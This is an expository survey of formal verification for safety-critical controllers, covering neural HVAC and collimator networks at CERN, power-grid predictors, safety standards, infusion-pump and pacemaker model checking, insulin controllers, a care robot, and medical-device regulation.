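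Hovaldt Højrup (2026), in *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems*, trained a network to imitate the predictive controller for another CERN building. The network needs about 460 times less computing time than the controller, and it kept temperatures within bounds for a simulated week. This was a closed-loop test, which the cooling tower study lacked, but it does not prove that temperatures will always stay within bounds.

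CERN uses a neural network to help align crystals that steer stray particles out of the LHC's beam. As a crystal rotates, the network reads two radiation signals and estimates whether the crystal is at the right angle. Operators make the decision, usually while the beam is weak, so a mistake is more likely to waste time or leave the crystal badly aligned than to cause immediate damage.

The network that classifies signals for crystal collimator alignment has not been formally verified. Before each classification, the program subtracts the signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and verifiers need special approximations for that step. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) instead searched for disturbances that make the network misclassify the signal. Some caused errors across several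 neighbouring stretches of the signal. Further training on such disturbances raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6%.

CERN isn't unusual in this respect. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, by Newcomb and Ochoa, reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and lists limited real-world validation among the persistent gaps. The review excludes company reports and other work outside academic publishing, so it may miss some industrial uses.

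### Networks for power grids

Grid operators repeatedly calculate how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines. A trained neural network can predict the answer much faster than the usual optimization can compute it. In 2020 Andreas Venzke, Guannan Qu, Steven Low and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis computed how wrong such predictions can be. Their networks had about 150 ReLU neurons in three layers, and their test grids had up to 300 buses, the points where lines, power stations and consumers connect.

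In one power-grid case, verification combines the neural network and the grid equations into a single optimization problem, with a yes/no variable for whether each neuron is active. The solver then looks for the demand pattern that causes the largest violation of a generator or line limit. Engineers can compare the size of that violation with the grid's safety margin, which they couldn't do with only a verdict of "unsafe".

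The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times larger than the worst violation found by sampling. The worst predictions occurred at the edges of the range of demands used in training. Training the network on a wider range than it would later face reduced the worst case.

However, the grid model uses the simplified "DC" approximation, which makes the equations linear by ignoring voltage differences and losses. The test grids were published benchmarks, not live systems.

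### What safety standards accept

Under functional-safety standards, engineers start with a risk analysis. They work out how much a protective function has to reduce the risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. CERN follows IEC 61508, the general standard, and its versions for process plants (IEC 61511) and machinery (IEC 62061).

For hardware, engineers calculate a failure probability. One fault tree in the slides by Fink and Fernández Adiego covers position feedbacks, relays, input and output cards and the PLC, and gives a 0.57% chance that the function fails when needed. It has no entry for programming errors, which are in the program from the start and have no table of failure rates. For software, the standards therefore grade development techniques by level and accept evidence that the team used suitable ones.

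Bonvoisin notes that the railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for SIL 3 and 4. Under that standard, a developer who omits a highly recommended technique must justify the alternative. A proof is therefore welcome evidence but not compulsory, and it doesn't remove the need for testing. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. French law has required an independent assessor for urban rail systems since 2002.

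Learned controllers fit poorly into this scheme. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, presented by Fink, Adiego and colleagues in September 2025, says that IEC 61511 doesn't cover neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The paper names three newer documents that address machine learning and recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI.

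None of the three documents sets out an approved way for a process plant to use a neural network. The first applies to cars, the second covers only robustness, and the third is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the guidance on functional safety and AI into requirements. It was still a draft in 2025.

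A plant can still use a neural network outside the safety instrumented system. In a cooling tower, the network could set the fan speed, and a conventional PLC could take over if the water got too warm. This arrangement is similar to the Simplex architecture. The safety case would then depend on the PLC, and a proof about the network would mainly help avoid wasted electricity and unnecessary shutdowns.

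## Case reports from care

In care, the environment model has to describe a patient, for whom there is no design specification. The main case studies differ in how much of the patient they model, and those on infusion pumps don't model the patient at all.

### Infusion pumps

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump delivers a painkiller at a steady rate and adds an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 adverse event reports for infusion pumps of all kinds, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls, according to slides by Lee (2011), *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation*. To help manufacturers and researchers, the FDA published a model of a generic PCA pump with 97 safety requirements.

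In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) modeled the pump's main state machine as timed automata and checked it with the model checker UPPAAL. Three of the researchers worked at the FDA. The model has more than 50 states and 100 transitions. It allows any button press or hardware fault at any moment, so the proofs hold whatever the user does.

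| Requirements | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized and proved | 20 | No bolus during the power-on self-test |
| Formalizable, but the model lacks the detail | 23 | Recalculate the remaining drug at the start of every bolus |
| Not formalizable, but testable on a finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates should be minimal |

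All 20 proofs succeeded, but some cover less than the original requirement. One requirement limits the length of the self-test. The model doesn't represent the test's duration, so Kim and colleagues proved only that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes too long. Another forbids a bolus while the pump is alarming. The formula printed for it includes only the unknown-drug alarm, which belongs to a stage that the pump completes before any infusion starts, so it doesn't rule out a bolus during an empty-reservoir alarm.

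The model does not include a patient, so none of the proofs limits the amount of drug in the blood. A pump could meet all 20 requirements and still give a frail patient too high a dose, as long as the dose is within the drug library's limits.

Kim and colleagues generated C code from the model, ran it on hardware from a used pump and tested the code against the model. A later dissertation, *Safety-Assured Model-Based Development of Real-Time Embedded Software for the Gpca Infusion Pump*, deals with timing requirements that hold in the model but fail on the hardware because of processing delays. Its method adjusts the timers to compensate. In the simplest case, if an alarm is due after 300 seconds and the hardware needs 0.2 seconds to sound it, the timer is set to 299.8 seconds.

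Other teams found faults in their own versions of the generic pump. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) tested whether a program could meet each component's requirements for all inputs. Five of the six components passed, and the sixth had a subtly wrong requirement. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) reports that some properties failed because the design model didn't behave as expected.

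Real pumps also come in many variants. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) treats the pump as a family with optional features and checks the whole family with one model checker. With ten optional features, checking each variant separately could take up to 1,024 checks.

### A pacemaker and a model heart

Pacemakers became a standard test case after 2007, when Boston Scientific released the specification of an older device for a public challenge (*End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013)). *Show, Don't Tell* (2024) cites a breakdown of 48 papers on the subject.

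A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in the atrium, an upper chamber of the heart, and one in the ventricle, a lower chamber. Normally the atrium beats first and the ventricle follows after a short delay. The pacemaker senses beats at both leads and sends a pulse if an expected beat is late.

Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, studied a known clinical hazard called endless loop tachycardia, in which the pacemaker itself drives the heart too fast:

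1. The ventricle beats early on its own.
2. The signal travels backwards and activates the atrium.
3. The pacemaker treats this as a normal atrial beat and, after the usual delay, paces the ventricle.
4. The paced beat also travels backwards, and the loop repeats.

For example, if the signal takes 200 milliseconds to travel back and the pacemaker waits another 150, each round takes 350 milliseconds, which gives about 171 beats per minute. The pacemaker's upper rate limit slows this to perhaps 120, but the heart then stays at 120 even while the patient rests. The pacemaker follows its rules at every step, so testing it without a heart can't reveal the problem.

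Jiang and colleagues formally defined the hazard as an endless run of the closed loop in which a sensed atrial beat follows every paced beat and the ventricle always beats at least as fast as the upper limit. The pacemaker is free of the hazard if no such run exists.

Their environment model is a series of hearts with different levels of detail. The most general heart has two independent sources of beats, one per chamber, and each can fire at any moment. It is meant to contain every pattern that the two leads could pick up from a real heart, along with many that no heart could produce. A proof that something never happens with this heart also covers all the more detailed ones. (Jiang and colleagues prove this for one step between levels of detail and say that the other steps are similar.)

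With the general heart model, they proved that for all 8,000 combinations of the pacemaker's settings, the time between ventricular events never exceeds a set maximum and the pacemaker never paces the ventricle too soon after the last event.

The search for the endless loop also found a run, but it was ambiguous because a healthy atrium beating fast during exercise gives the same pattern at the leads. Jiang and colleagues therefore switched to a heart model with a conduction path between the chambers, and stopped the atrium from beating faster than the upper limit on its own. The model checker still found a run, this time showing the real hazard.

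They then added a version of Boston Scientific's remedy. After eight suspicious beats in a row, the pacemaker ignores the atrial lead for 500 milliseconds after the next ventricular beat, which breaks the loop. With this addition, the model checker proved that no endless loop remains.

The proof covers a simplified version of the remedy. The real algorithm compares each backward delay with an earlier one from the same patient, but UPPAAL can't store past clock values, so the model checks whether the delay is between 150 and 200 milliseconds. A patient whose signal takes 250 milliseconds is outside that range.

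### A safety feature that broke a proved property

Jiang and colleagues also modelled a feature for patients whose atrium sometimes beats far too fast. Without it, a dual-chamber pacemaker would pass much of this speed on to the ventricle. The feature counts fast atrial beats and, if they persist, switches the pacemaker to a mode in which the ventricle's pace no longer depends on the atrium.

| Pacemaker model | Property | Result |
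|---|---|---|
| Basic | Both rate limits | proved |
| Basic | No endless loop | violated |
| With loop detection | Both rate limits, no endless loop | proved |
| With mode switch | Upper rate limit | proved |
| With mode switch | Lower rate limit | violated |
| With mode switch | No lasting fast pacing caused by a fast atrium | violated |

The lower limit fails when the pacemaker switches back to normal mode. Suppose the longest allowed gap between ventricular beats is 1,000 milliseconds and the delay between the chambers is 150. If an atrial beat triggers the switch 990 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, the pacemaker starts a new 150-millisecond wait, so the next pulse comes at 1,140. One beat this late is probably harmless, but the example shows why engineers have to repeat a proof after adding a feature, even one meant to improve safety.

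The last violation in the table is more serious. For a short time after each ventricular beat, the pacemaker ignores the atrial lead completely so it doesn't mistake the strong ventricular signal for an atrial beat. If the atrium beats every 250 milliseconds and every second beat falls in this period, the pacemaker measures gaps of 500 milliseconds. The feature counts only gaps under 350 milliseconds as fast, so it never switches modes, and the ventricle can stay at 120 beats per minute.

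Nobody has confirmed either fault in a real pacemaker. Jiang and colleagues point out that their pacemaker model may differ from the manufacturer's software, whose details they didn't have.

The proved lower limit also has a weakness, because it counts a pacing pulse as a ventricular event whether or not the heart responds. If a lead has moved and the pulses no longer trigger beats, the property still holds even though the heart may be beating too slowly or not at all. A stronger property would need a heart model in which pulses can fail to trigger beats, and a pacemaker that can detect such failures.

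Choosing the right heart model by hand takes medical knowledge. Jiang, Abbas and colleagues (2016) automated this step in *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees*. Their program starts with a heart model that covers all inputs, works through models of particular heart conditions, and gives physicians the most concrete counterexample it finds. Physicians still have to judge whether a real heart could behave that way.

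Implantable defibrillators have to recognize dangerous heart rhythms, so verifying them requires a richer heart model than verifying pacemakers does. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) proves that its model of a heart with a defibrillator has an exactly equivalent finite model. Reachability is therefore decidable for this model, although it is not for hybrid systems in general.

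### Insulin and the differences between patients

The most general heart model was enough to prove the pacemaker's two rate limits, because the pacemaker can always send a pulse when a beat is late, whoever the patient is. An insulin pump is different because no single dose suits every patient.

In a made-up example, a patient's blood glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, and a level below 70 is dangerous. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 25 in some patients and by 100 in others. This patient's glucose normally drops by 25.

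| The proof has to cover | Largest safe dose | This patient's glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, with drops from 25 to 100 per unit | 1.3 units | about 168 |
| This patient, with a drop of exactly 25 | 5.2 units | 70 |
| This patient on different days, with drops from 25 to 35 | 3.7 units | about 108 |

A proof that covers all patients allows so little insulin that this patient's glucose stays far too high. A proof for this patient alone allows enough, but it no longer holds once the patient changes. If exercise makes each unit of insulin lower glucose by 35, a dose of 5.2 units would bring it down to 18, which could be fatal. The third row is a compromise that requires knowing how much the patient varies from day to day.

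A controller can measure only part of the patient's state. A glucose sensor typically takes a reading every few minutes from fluid under the skin, where changes appear later than in the blood. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute and the sensor lags by 10 minutes, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high. A pacemaker with two leads detects only the times at which two small regions of the heart become active.

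The three rows show two ways of handling these differences: a proof over a range of parameters and a proof for each patient. Sirman and colleagues use a proof for each patient for their vancomycin controller. The sepsis study averages groups of patients and uses neither method.

Developers also test controllers on virtual patients. The best-known simulator for this is the UVA/Padova simulator for type 1 diabetes, which the FDA accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Simulation speeds up development, but it doesn't prove that a controller is safe, because the simulator contains a limited number of virtual patients and each test follows one sequence of meals.

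Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, learned the patient model instead. Their networks predict future glucose from past glucose and insulin. Some of the networks predict quantiles, levels that glucose should stay above or below with a chosen probability. A mixed-integer program then selects the insulin dose that keeps the average prediction closest to the target, subject to limits on the quantile predictions that reduce the risk of very low or very high glucose.

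The controller therefore solves a small verification problem every time it chooses a dose, but the guarantee applies only to the learned model of the patient. The model's quantiles are estimated from past data, so an unusual illness can make them wrong. The controller can also fail to find an acceptable dose when the predictions are too uncertain, and Dutta and colleagues discuss how to handle this.

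The evaluation used data from 17 patients, with 40 nights each, and virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator. The 680 nights of patient data are stronger evidence about these 17 people than about other patients. Even if a method worked perfectly for 17 randomly chosen patients, it could still fail for up to about 16% of all patients, at 95% confidence.

### A care robot's household rules

Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, was installed in a house at the University of Hertfordshire, where more than 50 sensors track doors, chairs and appliances. Its high-level decisions follow 31 default rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do these actions". In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) translated the rules into a model and checked it with the model checker SPIN.

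They verified four properties:

- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident has sat on the sofa for an hour with the television on, the robot eventually comes and offers to watch too.
- At 5 p.m., the robot comes to believe that medicine is due.

The resident is the main source of uncertainty, so Webster and colleagues modeled the resident in four ways. Three of the models use a log of a real person's activities in the house over about four and a half days. The ranges in the table cover the four properties.

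| Model of the resident | Activities to choose from | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 302,160 to 576,317 | 9.7 to 18 |
| Exact replay of 21 hours of the log | no choice | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3.3 to 8.4 |
| Activities from the log, chosen freely | 26 | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 |
| Overlapping activities, such as eating while sitting | 133 | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 |

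All four properties held in every model. Each property took less than 15 minutes to check, which is quick enough to repeat the check whenever someone changes a rule. The replay covers only 21 hours because the full log produced more distinct names than SPIN allows.

The medicine property is weaker than the original requirement that the robot should remind the resident. The formula requires only that the robot believes medicine is due, so a robot that never spoke could satisfy it. Webster and colleagues overstate this result when they later write that they showed the robot always gives the reminder.

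The same property may even be undesirable. In the most detailed model, the resident can take medicine before 5 p.m., and the proof shows that the robot still comes to believe that medicine is due. If the resident took the 5 p.m. dose early and forgot, a reminder could lead them to take it twice. A better property would require a reminder only when the resident hasn't taken the dose.

The model also assumes that all sensors are accurate. The term "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that reaches the kitchen hours later still satisfies the first property. The log comes from a single person, and a resident with dementia or frequent visitors might behave very differently. Webster and colleagues call the four properties a small subset of the robot's requirements and present the study as a proof of concept.

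Newer tests of household robots cover more safety-critical tasks. *HomeLoop* (2026) defines checks for 24 simulated tasks, including that no wrong pill box is within the resident's reach and that the robot doesn't call emergency services without cause. A program evaluates these checks on individual simulated runs, so a pass shows only that the robot met them in those runs. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), a home robot that gives medicine incorrectly or fails to raise an alarm could put lives at risk, and the rules for such robots are likely to be complex.

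### What patients use today

Masci, Ayoub and colleagues write that the generic PCA pump "is not yet a real medical device". The pacemaker proofs cover a model built from published descriptions, and Care-O-bot's proofs cover a research house. Jiang and colleagues describe one study that came closer to a product, in which Wiggelinkhuizen modelled the firmware design of a Vitatron pacemaker. The full design combined with a heart model had too many states to check at high heart rates. A check of one part quickly found an already known deadlock.

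Automated insulin delivery, by contrast, is in everyday use. In 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system that adjusts insulin automatically between meals. In 2023 it cleared the iLet system, which adapts its doses to the user over time. The main public evidence for both comes from clinical trials. Manufacturers may use formal methods internally, but they haven't published any proofs for outsiders to assess.

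### What regulators ask for

The international standard IEC 62304, which covers medical-device software, dates from 2006. It requires more thorough development work for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury, but it doesn't require a formal proof. Jiang and colleagues later overstated the case when they wrote that medical-device software had no well-established standards.

In its 2023 guidance on software in medical devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for a risk assessment, software requirements, a design description, and evidence from verification and testing. Its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps also recommends a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. A formal proof can support such a claim but doesn't replace testing, and for a new type of automated dosing the FDA normally expects clinical data too.

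This seems right for the proofs described above. The pump proofs show that certain software states never occur together, which testing can't establish, but they can't show that patients receive the right amount of painkiller.

Changing a learned component after approval used to be difficult, because a significant change generally needs a new submission. Since a change in US law in 2022, a manufacturer can have a "predetermined change control plan" authorized along with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on such plans for AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

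1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data and the acceptance criteria.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a glucose model every year on new data. If a new version meets the criteria in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

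Formal verification could fit well into the second part. The protocol could require a verifier to prove, for every retrained network, that it orders no insulin when the measured glucose is below 70. For a small network this open-loop check might take minutes, and a failed proof would automatically block the release. The FDA's guidance doesn't include this check. The new version would still have to pass the plan's other tests.

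The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to follow the state of the art in development, risk management, verification and validation, but doesn't mention formal proof. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. When a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't require a new assessment.
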